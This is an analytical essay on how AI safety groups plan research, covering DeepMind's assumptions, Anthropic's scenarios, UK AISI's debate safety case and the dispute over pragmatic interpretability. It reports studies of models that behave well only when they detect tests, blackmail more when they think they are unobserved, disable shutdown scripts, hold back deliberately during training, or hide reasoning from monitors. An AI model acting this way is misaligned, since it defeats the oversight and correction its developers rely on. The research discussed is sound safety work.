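| Timelines are uncertain, and AGI by 2030 is plausible | Forecasts range from this decade to the second half of the century | Prefer methods that developers can apply at short notice | Almost nothing |
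| AI may accelerate its own development | Some economic models and surveys of researchers allow for it | Use AI to speed up safety research as well | AI does most AI research, and progress does not speed up |
| Progress is approximately continuous | Scores on broad tests rise fairly smoothly with computing power | Test methods on each new generation, and leave the risks of far more capable systems for later | A model becomes reliable at many tasks at once after a modest increase in inputs |

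A reader can turn the assumption about the current paradigm into a forecast. Shah and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Sevilla and others, who concluded that shortages of power, chips or data would probably not prevent a training run in 2030 about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. If training runs grow fourfold a year, that increase takes between six and seven years, and the largest runs should have grown about 64-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2026. A much smaller increase would be an early sign that the assumption may be wrong. But OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 used, so this check depends on outside estimates.

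The evidence that AI can surpass humans is strongest for narrow tasks. In 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. This gap implies that the program would score 98.8 per cent against that player. For broader abilities, Shah and colleagues point to a trend towards general-purpose systems and say they looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at the human level and found none. They admit that this last argument is somewhat anecdotal.

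The assumption about timelines is nearly impossible to refute, because it is consistent both with AGI in 2028 and with no AGI by 2040. The evidence mostly shows that forecasts are unstable. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061, but in a 2023 survey that date was 2047. The assumption still leads DeepMind to favour methods that fit into the way developers already train models, rather than theoretical work that might take decades.

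The case for acceleration includes a simple growth model. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *I* the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = θ *A*^(−β) *I*^λ

where θ is a constant, β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers *c*, better software means more effort, so *I* = *cA*. Substituting this gives

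d*A*/d*t* = θ *c*^λ *A*^(λ−β+1)

The growth rate then keeps rising if λ/β is greater than 1, and falls if it is less than 1. Erdil and others estimated this ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, so the data do not rule out a value of 1. Their median estimate for other kinds of software was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes it overestimate growth, and the arrival of new computers, which makes it underestimate growth. Shah and colleagues therefore claim only that acceleration is plausible. Like the claim about timelines, this is hard to prove wrong.

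A single event could refute the assumption of approximate continuity. Shah and colleagues can tolerate sudden improvements if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. They would worry if a model went from failing at many tasks to doing them reliably in one step. They found only a few jumps of that size even on single tasks. One was GPT-3's improvement on mathematical word problems, which followed a more than tenfold increase in computation.

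Some apparent jumps in capability come from the way researchers score a test. Suppose an answer is ten words long and counts as correct only if every word is right. A model that gets each word right 80 per cent of the time will score about 11 per cent, and one that gets each word right 95 per cent of the time will score about 60 per cent. Steady improvement in word accuracy can therefore look like a sudden jump in the test score. Shah and colleagues concede that this may be little comfort, because users often care about the whole answer.

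Another reason outsiders will struggle to check continuity is that Shah and colleagues measure it against inputs such as computing power and research effort, rather than time. If AI takes over the research, effort could multiply within months, and an enormous improvement in that time would still count as continuous. In 2026 Anthropic advertised its model Claude Opus 5 as a "step change improvement", but the phrase doesn't show whether the improvement was out of proportion to the inputs.

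None of the five assumptions had clearly failed by October 2026. This supports them only weakly, because the argument about the paradigm covers the years to 2030 and two of the others claim only that something is possible.

The list also leaves out assumptions that matter just as much. Shah and colleagues say elsewhere that their plan against misuse assumes dangerous abilities will appear in large models from a few central developers. If these abilities come from combining several easily copied components, a criminal could rebuild one component without its safeguards. They also note that criminals could switch to another company's model with weaker protections. The five listed assumptions are all about how AI will develop, so the plan could fail because of what attackers or competitors do even if all five hold.

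### A split by scenario: Anthropic

Anthropic's three scenarios concern one uncertainty, which is how difficult it will be to make advanced AI safe. The essay pairs each scenario with a plan:

- **Optimistic:** existing methods are largely sufficient. Anthropic's safety research then matters less, and it may turn to helping policymakers with the wider effects of AI.
- **Intermediate:** a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic's main job is to find safe ways to train powerful systems and to spread them.
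- **Pessimistic:** the problem is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic's job is to gather evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions can prevent the development of dangerous systems.

Anthropic's scenarios include what the company would do if its assumptions were wrong, which lists of assumptions often leave out. The same research could also be useful for different reasons in different scenarios. Anthropic wants methods that make AI systems safer and methods that measure how safe they are. In the pessimistic scenario, the methods for making systems safer fail, but their failure is evidence that the problem cannot be solved, and the measurements could convince other people of this.

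It is hard to tell which scenario is the real one. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until someone builds a very powerful system. A model that passes a demanding set of honesty tests may be honest, or it may be good enough at deception to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest model would pass with probability 0.95 and a deceptive one with probability 0.90. Someone who began with even odds should then raise the chance that the model is honest to only about 51 per cent. In 2023 Anthropic thought that telling the two cases apart would be very difficult with interpretability (examining the model's internal workings) and nearly impossible without it.

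Anthropic responds to this problem by saying that people should act as though the pessimistic scenario may be true unless they have sufficient evidence against it. But the essay gives no probabilities for the scenarios and does not define sufficient evidence, so two readers could disagree about whether the same results were sufficient. The essay was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, with no note about which scenario the evidence from the intervening three years supported.

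Some of Anthropic's later publications are more specific. In the essay, Anthropic promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if safety standards could be met. It made such commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has since rewritten. Buhl and colleagues cite the 2024 version as a commitment to write documents similar to safety cases for future systems that cross capability thresholds. An outsider can check a published threshold more easily than a scenario. However, capability tests measure how much damage a system could do and provide little evidence of how hard it is to make the system safe, since a model could cross every threshold in any of the three scenarios.

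In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak finds no explanation of why other AI companies would pay attention to the safety work Anthropic publishes, or of how Anthropic would resist the strong incentives to move faster. The first gap concerns the adoption link and matters most in the pessimistic scenario, where Anthropic's whole contribution is a warning, which is worthless unless governments and competitors respond.

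### A one-line entry: the Shallow Review

The 2025 Shallow Review, the third in the series, covers technical safety research from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025. Arb Research collected more than 3,000 links to papers, forum posts and other pages, and kept about 800. The reviewers used language models to filter and sort the links, then checked the results by hand because the automated searches had missed things. They describe the review as shallow because they were not specialists in most of the roughly 70 agendas and spent only about two hours on each. Ten friends in the field read the draft, and the reviewers then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

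Most entries give a theory of change, a "target case" and the alignment problems that the agenda would help with if it succeeded. The target case is how difficult alignment would have to be for the work to matter. The last two are the reviewers' best guesses, so the researchers doing the work might disagree. Three entries show how much these short theories of change vary in quality.

#### Iterative alignment

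Iterative alignment means repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its outputs. Teams at most AI companies do this, and the reviewers estimate that it occupies the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff. Its theory of change is a list of about ten assumptions, including these:

- language models do not seem very dangerous and may lead to AGI;
- alignment is easier than the dangerous capabilities;
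- training does not produce a system with a hidden goal that it works towards;
- a model will find it hard to deceive people at its first attempt;
- training a model to do what people want also teaches it to avoid what they do not want.

This list is unusually candid, and a reader could look for evidence against several of the items. The last one, for example, depends on how far the effects of training spread. The review has a separate entry on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow antisocial task makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. This suggests that good and bad behaviour are connected inside the model. If so, teaching one good habit could encourage others, but one mistake in training could also do widespread harm. The entry on iterative alignment doesn't specify which result would count against the assumption.

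It also leaves out which assumptions matter most and how they connect the work to lower risk. Nobody is responsible for checking them. The reviewers call the agenda leaderless and wrote its theory of change from the outside, so an assumption could fail without any of the 500 people thinking it was their job to notice.

#### Unlearning

Unlearning means trying to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The theory of change is roughly that if a model has learned something dangerous, such as how to make a virus more harmful, developers can make it safer by erasing what it learned, which costs less than retraining it. Apart from the cost comparison, this mostly repeats the description of the method. Like an unlabelled arrow in a logic model, it links the method to the outcome with little explanation of why one should lead to the other.

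A fuller version would have to state four assumptions: that the knowledge is gone rather than hidden, that an attacker cannot easily restore it, that the model remains useful, and that the attacker cannot get the same help from another model. Shah and colleagues doubt the first and third. They wrote in 2025 that removing a dangerous ability completely had so far proved elusive, and that the attempt might damage legitimate uses too much to be practical. Under the theory as the review states it, a researcher could show that a model no longer answers questions about viruses and declare success, even if the model still had the knowledge.

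#### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI system reads this reasoning for signs of deception or other bad intentions. The theory is that the monitor can catch a harmful plan before the model carries it out. According to the entry, this works only if the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model reaches its answer and training does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning.

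This is the best of the three entries because that condition gives researchers something to test, and some have since tested it. The condition also matters for training. If a developer penalises a model whenever the monitor finds a bad intention in its reasoning, the model may stop having bad intentions, or it may just stop writing them down. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to avoid using the monitor's verdicts in training. However, the entry sets no threshold for how much of the reasoning can be misleading. If 5 per cent were misleading, a monitor might still catch most harmful plans, unless that 5 per cent contained all of them.

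The target case is less helpful, because the reviewers mark this agenda "average" but their key defines only optimistic, pessimistic and worst cases. The agenda depends on faithful reasoning, which the key lists as a feature of the optimistic case. A reader would not guess from the label that the agenda makes at least one assumption the reviewers class as optimistic.

### A safety case used as a plan

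The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses unfinished safety cases to decide what to study. According to UK AISI's May 2025 research agenda, the team takes a promising proposal, drafts the safety case that the proposal would support if it worked, and looks for claims without evidence. The team then tries to restate each gap as a problem in an existing field, such as theoretical computer science, and to fund experts who have not worked on alignment before. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) explains that breaking up a safety claim also lets researchers work on its parts at the same time.

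These drafts are detailed even where their writers have to guess. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* explains that people can find holes in a detailed sketch more easily than in a high-level argument. But a sketch with guessed details applies to fewer systems.

#### The debate sketch

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses a system slightly better than people at AI research. The system works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, produces something like a research paper, and is then reset. It could sabotage the research, for example by faking results, and people cannot check all of its work because it knows more than they do.

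The proposed solution is to train the system through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides who is right, and the developer rewards the winner. In the version the sketch uses, one debater breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates the probability that each is true. The hope is that honesty becomes the best strategy, because an opponent will expose a false claim. The top-level claim, that the system will not cause unacceptable harm, then depends on four others:

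1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. A system with so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Each of these splits into smaller claims until the argument reaches some evidence or an empty box. For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with an imaginary one in which the debaters explore every possible argument and counterargument, and simulated human judges assess every line. That debate would be too long to run in practice. But a single game of Go between strong players gives some evidence about which moves were best without exploring every alternative, and a short debate between strong debaters might do the same. The claim therefore holds only if the short debate gives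 almost the same answer as the exhaustive one and the exhaustive one is usually right.

The sketch also lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. For example, a debater could use the same word with different meanings in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part would not notice. Listing defeaters shows readers in advance what failure would look like, and none of the other three forms does this as systematically.

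The gaps in the argument lead to a list of research problems:

| Claim without enough support | Why the argument needs it | Research that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training can find the honest strategy in a realistic time | The existing mathematical result covers a simpler kind of game | Prove a result for realistic training, or design a debate that needs less computation |
| The system does not avoid strategies that would earn it more reward | It might hold back a good argument so that training does not reinforce it | Build models that hold back on purpose, and test ways to detect this |
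| Small errors in the estimated probabilities do not change the final answer | Training will only ever produce approximately perfect debaters | Find out how often this is true of real questions, or design a debate that does not need it |
| Human judges do not make large systematic errors | Training would reward the system for exploiting them | Measure judges' errors on questions with known answers |

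Buhl and colleagues left two evidence boxes empty. One is for the third row of the table. The other is for their belief that holding back ("exploration hacking") is the main way training could go wrong, which they describe as mostly a hunch.

#### How errors could add up

The fourth claim shows why precise statements help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system takes 1,000 actions per session, that 0.1 per cent of its actions are bad, and that it needs ten bad actions in one session to sabotage the research. It will take one bad action per session on average. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in a session is about one in nine million. But the system could instead behave perfectly in nine sessions and take ten bad actions in the tenth. Its average error rate would still be 0.1 per cent, but it would sabotage one session in ten.

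A low average error rate is therefore not enough. UK AISI makes the same point in its agenda, noting that the standard theory treats errors as random, but a sufficiently advanced system might choose when to make them. To limit this risk, the sketch includes resetting the data centre, continuing to train the system and running repeated debates about the final paper. It also records how these measures could fail. For instance, the system might interfere with the reset or mislead its readers with statements that are technically true.

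#### Limits of the method

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues depends on the claim that they have identified every relevant kind of failure. They propose to support it with expert advice and attempts to break the argument, but no single observation could show in advance that the claim is false. They also accept that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. UK AISI has said more generally that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for the most advanced AI systems.

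*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that most alignment safety cases try to justify a system after its developers have built it. In industries where accidents can kill people, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards. The debate sketch avoids part of this criticism, since its authors wrote it before anyone had built the system. But they started with a technique they already favoured and asked what it would need to work. Engineers who started with the hazards might have chosen a different technique. The sketch can show what is missing from the case for debate, but not whether debate is the best technique to fund.

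### A test for load-bearing assumptions

Even a careful list of assumptions can give a trivial one as much space as a vital one. To tell them apart, a research group can suppose that an assumption is false and ask what work would still be worth doing. If nearly all of the work would be, the assumption is not vital.

Shah and colleagues consider what would happen if their assumption about the current paradigm failed, and the answer depends on how it fails. If progress stalls, much of their research becomes less relevant, but so does the danger it was meant to reduce. If another paradigm takes over, the danger remains but many of their plans no longer fit, and they say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach. The most important assumption is therefore that nothing will replace current methods, not that those methods will keep improving. Yet the summary at the front of their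 paper lists only four assumptions and mentions the current paradigm only in passing, under "no human ceiling".

By the same test, the other assumptions on DeepMind's list differ in importance. If AI does not accelerate its own development, researchers have more time and lose very little. If AGI is certainly many decades away, the current work keeps some value, but more of the money should go to slow theoretical research. It would be much worse if progress were not continuous, because tests on one generation of models would no longer prepare developers for the next, and the risks that DeepMind had left for later could arrive without warning. Computer security and monitoring would still be worth having, but Shah and colleagues admit that protection becomes too expensive if progress is unpredictable enough.

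Unlearning does badly on this test as a defence against misuse, because little of the work is worth continuing for that purpose if attackers can restore what developers erase with little effort. Chain-of-thought monitoring does a little better. If models' written reasoning turns out to be misleading, the monitors lose most of their value, but the experiments that revealed the problem would give developers a reason to work on tools that examine a model's internal computations.

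One reader of UK AISI's debate agenda commented that he did not expect debate to work, but thought solving many of the smaller problems would be useful anyway. Research on systematic human error, for example, would help with any method that trains AI on people's judgements. A member of the team agreed that it was important for some of the ideas not to depend on debate. He added that the exercise had persuaded him exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than he had thought.

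Researchers can unintentionally cheat on this test, because almost any project has some value in almost any circumstances. In a stricter version, the group asks which of next year's projects it would start today if it already knew that the assumption was false. Suppose the group with the deception detector learned that the signal the detector relies on disappears in more capable models. The group would have no reason to keep refining the detector or talking with companies about installing it. It might still want to finish its collection of verified examples of deliberate falsehood, since anyone building a different kind of detector would need them.

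## Planning backward from a goal, or following curiosity

Backward planning, which Anderson taught to neighbourhood groups, means choosing work by starting from the desired outcome and asking what must come before it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out a version for AI safety research and started a dispute about whether anyone can plan an important discovery.

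The company's mechanistic interpretability team wrote the essay after changing direction. It had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, which means working out as completely as possible what they compute. It gave up this goal partly because of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can label.

### From a distant goal to an experiment

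The team starts with a theory of change for making AGI go well. It then picks a North Star, a problem on the theory's critical path, which means that the plan depends on somebody solving it. The North Star usually concerns future systems, so the team translates it into a proxy task that it can attempt on today's models and whose result it can measure. Finally, it tries the simplest methods first. Three of its examples show the first three steps:

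| Theory of change | North Star | Proxy task |
|---|---|---|
| Developers need to know how well aligned future models are | Stop models from acting differently during tests | Take a model that behaves better when it notices a test, and remove the effect |
| Developers need to catch an AI that is scheming against them | Identify hidden goals in powerful future systems | Train a model to have a secret goal, and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can discover it |
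| Developers need more control over what a model learns from its training data | Stop a model from relying on a misleading cue that nobody can remove from the data | Put the cue in every training example, and stop the model from learning it without changing the data |

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025), who leads the team, describes choosing projects through a series of filters. The team lists everything that might help, keeps what is on the critical path, and then narrows that to what interpretability researchers are unusually good at and can study on today's models.

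Safety researchers have a particular need for proxies. Rohin Shah, the first author of DeepMind's list of assumptions, explains why in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*. The natural way to find out whether a well-behaved system is aligned would be to let it become strong enough to take over and see whether it does. Nobody can do this safely, so researchers need substitutes, many of which give results sooner.

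The first row of the table comes from work at Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well because it recognised them. A team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When the researchers subtracted the difference from that activity during a repeat of the tests, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

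Nanda's team judges a proxy task by whether success on it would change the team's mind about the North Star. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception. In the Sonnet experiment, the pattern that Lindsey's team subtracted might have included something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts this but recommends checking for it.

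An investigation of models that resist being shut down shows why the team tries simple methods first. While solving maths problems, some models disabled a script that would have switched them off, even after being told to allow it. The team read the written reasoning of one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and concluded that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its internal activity. Their explanation may not cover every model, because Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after this clarification.

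### Rules for exploration

The team also approves of projects that start from curiosity, as long as the researchers follow some rules. One rule is to work in a setting that looks useful under several theories of change, such as records of how a new model behaved during training. Anything the model learned in training should show up in those records, whatever turns out to matter later. The team is more sceptical of studying very small models or models trained to misbehave, because their quirks may not appear in more advanced systems.

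The researchers should also set a time limit before they start. The team aims for two weeks but accepts that some experiments take longer. It recommends stopping every few days to ask what the main idea is. At the end, the researchers look for a proxy task that would show they have found something real, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they may extend the limit once. The limit applies to an approach rather than a problem, so they can spend another two weeks trying a different approach to the same problem.

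Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin worked roughly like this in a project that the team supervised. They compared a model trained to reason at length with the simpler model it came from. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. This suggested that the simpler model could already reconsider but did not do so at the right times. They then had the simpler model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

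They chose this test after seeing their first results, which the team allows. Choosing tests this way makes exploration easier, but a researcher can always look for a test that a favourite idea will pass. A test is more convincing if the idea predicts something the researcher has not yet observed.

Researchers also disagree about what the tests should measure. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* recommends judging explanations partly by what they enable people to do. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* replies that usefulness and understanding are different. In its example, a tool that learns to answer questions about a model's internal activity may be useful without explaining how the model works.

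### The beliefs behind the procedure

The team says its approach rests on the beliefs that the main priority is for AGI to go well and that the research should produce benefits within about ten years. It thinks much of the approach would still make sense if either belief were false. Scientists who simply want to understand neural networks would have less use for a North Star but would still need objective tests. If AGI were 20 years away, the work would be less urgent, but quick feedback would still help.

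Two other beliefs seem to matter more. One is that the first dangerous systems will resemble current language models, which is close to the assumption about the current paradigm on DeepMind's list. The team concedes that people who doubt this should be less enthusiastic about its approach, and about nearly all experimental safety research. The other is that long-term progress generally breaks into shorter steps with visible results. If the most valuable projects show nothing for years, researchers who check after two weeks could abandon them along with the worthless ones.

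### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, a researcher who used to work at OpenAI, raised this problem in a comment on Google DeepMind's essay. His argument has roughly three premises:

1. Nobody could have justified the most important discoveries with a theory of change in advance.
2. Demanding a theory of change steers researchers away from such work.
3. Solving the alignment problem may require a discovery of this kind.

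If all three are true, the demand may exclude the work that would solve the problem.

#### Could anyone have planned the great discoveries?

Ngo, who calls the first premise a provocative version of his view, asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting, before they had developed their theories, how those theories would change the world. The discovery of X-rays also supports him. Wilhelm Röntgen noticed them in 1895 while studying electrical discharges, and doctors were using them within months. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answered the DeepMind essay with the history of Venetian glassmaking. Workshops in Venice were making clear glass for fine drinking vessels long before anyone built a telescope, although the glassmakers were earning a living as well as satisfying their curiosity.

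But people did plan some breakthroughs. Bell Labs, the research arm of an American telephone company, wanted a better switch and amplifier than the vacuum tube. It assigned physicists to study semiconductors, and they built the first transistor in 1947. Even Newton's case is mixed, because he used observations from the Royal Observatory at Greenwich, which Charles II had founded to improve navigation at sea.

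The premise is therefore more plausible for detailed plans than for broad ones. These examples also count any important use, expected or not, as a success. But safety researchers need one particular result, and a discovery could have many important, unexpected uses without making AI safer.

#### Does the demand exclude important work?

A demand for plans can keep out good research. The biochemist Katalin Karikó had a clear medical purpose for her work on messenger RNA, which later made some of the COVID-19 vaccines possible, but she struggled for years to convince grant reviewers. A theory of change may therefore protect a project only if other people find it plausible.

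Practical demands can also lead to fundamental science. Louis Pasteur studied fermentation partly because a manufacturer in Lille wanted help with spoiled beetroot alcohol, and this research contributed to the germ theory of disease. This depends largely on whether the people who set the goal let researchers follow an unexpected result. The DeepMind rules allow this only as long as the researchers can keep finding tests.

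#### Does alignment need a breakthrough?

The history of public health supports both answers to this question. London built its main sewers in the 1860s largely because officials thought foul air caused disease. They were wrong, but the sewers kept waste out of drinking water and helped end cholera epidemics. Surgeons, however, had little success against infected wounds until Joseph Lister applied Pasteur's work on germs.

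The forum comment *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that alignment may be more like surgery. Understanding a model deeply might guarantee that it reports its beliefs honestly, whereas pragmatic work may only strengthen existing safety strategies.

Ngo accepts that engineering could make AI safer, but thinks this would involve luck and that engineering can also do harm. He does not claim that everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles, but he prefers scientific work that might explain something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance that a solution works. He also worries that pragmatic interpretability will drift from making models safer to producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

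### Three replies

#### Most progress is incremental

In the discussion below the essay, Shah replied that the great majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work. Nanda agreed that such work could greatly reduce the risk. He did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, and thought that searching for a completely new approach might achieve even more or might waste a lot of time.

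Shah's claim about progress depends on whether one counts advances or adds up their value. If 99 small improvements are worth 1 unit each and one breakthrough is worth 200, 99 per cent of the advances are incremental but the breakthrough provides two-thirds of the value. DeepMind's team accepts that the value of research may be distributed this way.

Shah has a better argument. He was surprised that Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent, because he thinks this fits badly with Ngo's doubts about incremental work. In complex situations, Shah expects the chance of success to follow a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. Its standard form is

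p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

where p is the chance of a good outcome and x measures how well prepared the world is. The slope is p(1 − p). An extra 0.1 units of preparation therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points if p is 50 per cent, but only 0.1 points if p is 1 per cent. People who think the world has a middling chance should expect many modest improvements to help.

Shah acknowledges some exceptions. For example, there might be a 70 per cent chance that the world is almost certain to be fine and a 30 per cent chance that it is almost certain to be doomed. If "almost certain" means 99 per cent, the overall chance of a good outcome is about 70 per cent, but the extra preparation adds only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.1 on a single curve at the same overall chance.

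However, Ngo mainly doubts whether incremental work has a positive effect at all. Shah replies that any part of AI safety, including fundamental science, has at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse. He expects the combined effect of incremental work to be clearly positive, while Ngo wants work that is unlikely to backfire, so more evidence about past breakthroughs would not settle their disagreement.

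#### There is already plenty of curiosity

The DeepMind team expects the field to do more curiosity-driven research than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing kind. The team wants some people to continue this research, but thinks the next researcher should probably move towards pragmatic work. This reply could be correct even if Ngo is right about Newton and Darwin, but it relies on the team's impression of what other people are doing. The team admits it has trouble telling whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work there should be.

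#### Curiosity helped to create the danger

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, agrees that curiosity often drives important discoveries. But he suspects it also drove most AI progress until commercial motives took over in recent years. He would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, because they might do harm by neglecting strategy.

Research driven by curiosity can quickly lead to practical uses, as it did in nuclear physics. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission while investigating what forms when neutrons hit uranium. Less than seven years later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs.

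Ngo disputes Dai's account of AI. He says early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field put this aside when it began to build ever larger neural networks and pursue measurable results. On this view, too little curiosity caused the trouble. Ngo admits that such a story is easy to fit to the past. He suggests checking whether researchers were slow to adopt deep learning because it explained so little about thought, but he had not done so.

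Interpretability research partly supports Dai. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field's usefulness by listing discoveries that led to better AI systems. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of explaining image classifiers to find a classifier that beat its rivals. Such cases show that understanding AI systems can have practical value, but many of the benefits were to capabilities rather than safety.

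### Exploring first and testing afterwards

Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five people when the essay appeared, takes an approach between these positions. It starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries many methods until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

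One project that Lindsey supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot adopts. The researchers, led by Christina Lu, worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a pattern of internal activity that seemed to correspond to this character. This gave them their first measurable question, which was whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to manipulate without making it less capable. Google DeepMind accepts that the project might have produced nothing useful if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start.

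The work on Sonnet's awareness of tests also began with curiosity. Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use rather than being tested, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Nanda's team uses this work as its main example of backward planning. Reasoning from a theory of change to a proxy task explains why the result matters, but Lindsey's team did not find the result that way.

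This case weakens the argument for planning every project backward, but it does not show that unlimited exploration works for everyone. Lindsey's team was among the first to examine the internals of new models, and had private training data where it had a good chance of finding something interesting. DeepMind's team also credits Lindsey's team with unusually good judgement about which leads to follow. Researchers without these advantages have more reason to set a time limit on exploration.

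### How much time is left

The choice also depends on how long people have before AI becomes dangerous. In an invented example, a fundamental project takes 15 years and has a 5 per cent chance of producing a result worth 100 units. An incremental project takes two years and has a 50 per cent chance of producing a result worth 4 units. With unlimited time, the fundamental project has the higher expected value, at 5 units compared with 2.

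A result that comes too late has no value here. If there is a 90 per cent chance that dangerous AI is more than two years away, the incremental project has an expected value of 1.8 units. The fundamental project is better only if there is more than a 36 per cent chance that dangerous AI is more than 15 years away. If dangerous AI takes longer to arrive, the incremental project's methods are also less likely to still work on the systems that matter.

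People may be able to change how much time researchers have. One commenter on the DeepMind essay suggested that researchers who fear they have too little time should consider campaigning for more. But in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that he thought nobody could stop the technology's progress, though people could change the order in which they built things. If so, researchers have more reason to plan backward, because curiosity alone does not ensure that the most urgent safety methods arrive first.

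AI could also shorten the 15 years by doing fundamental research itself. Resolution, an alignment research organisation, plans to automate alignment research. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, Ngo worries that this will also speed up the development of more powerful AI, because a system that can do alignment research is very similar to one that can improve AI's capabilities.

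### One researcher or the whole field

A field can support both kinds of work, even if a single researcher may have to choose between them. DeepMind's advice is mainly about what the next researcher should do, and its team regards ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Ngo is more worried that a new generation of researchers will give up on fundamental progress before learning what it would look like.

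A simple model shows how both concerns could be justified. Suppose that n people do incremental work, m people do fundamental work, and the total value is 10√n + 5√m, so that each extra person in an area adds less than the one before. A field of 100 people then does best with 80 on incremental work and 20 on fundamental work, for a total value of about 112, compared with 100 if everyone does incremental work. An extra incremental researcher adds about twice as much as an extra fundamental researcher when the field is split evenly, but about half as much when 95 of the 100 already do incremental work.

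The best advice therefore depends on how many people already do each kind of work. Funders can also upset the balance by all applying the same test. For example, each might reasonably prefer projects that will be useful within ten years, but if all of them do, nobody will fund slower work. Funding a mix of projects also provides little protection against harmful research, because one project that speeds up dangerous AI can affect everyone.

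Somebody must also provide places where people can do fundamental work. Ngo thinks an organisation can reasonably hire people for research directions it has already defined. But he fears Resolution could become the main centre for principled alignment research without encouraging unusual ideas. He is not a neutral judge, since Resolution had recently withdrawn a job offer to him.

Another commenter on the DeepMind essay proposed that researchers could go ahead with a project that has no proxy task if they explained why one would be hard to find and why they expected the work to be worthwhile without it. The commenter called this a much higher bar, because other researchers would find the reasoning harder to understand and check.

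## Testing a theory when the final outcome cannot be observed

Nobody can observe a catastrophe that a safety method prevented, so the evidence for a theory of change in AI safety must come from its earlier steps. A research group can find out whether a deception detector works on a new model, whether a developer installs it and whether a warning from it delays a release. Evaluators of social programmes have a milder version of this problem when they cannot set up a control group, and they have a method for dealing with it.

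### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator who worked with the federal auditor-general, introduced contribution analysis in 1999. As Nielsen and Lemire (2026) recount in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, he first wanted to help agencies make better use of performance data they already had. He later developed it into a way of studying cause and effect in programmes too complex for an experiment. BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis* describes six steps:

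1. State the question. The evaluators decide which result they want to explain and what else could have produced it. They also ask whether a programme of this size could plausibly have made an important contribution, and may stop here if it could not.
2. Write down the theory of change, including the assumptions behind each link and the links that people dispute.
3. Collect the existing evidence on the results, the links and the other influences.
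4. Assemble a "contribution story" from this evidence and look for its weakest points.
5. Gather new evidence on those points.
6. Revise the story, and return to an earlier step if it is still weak.

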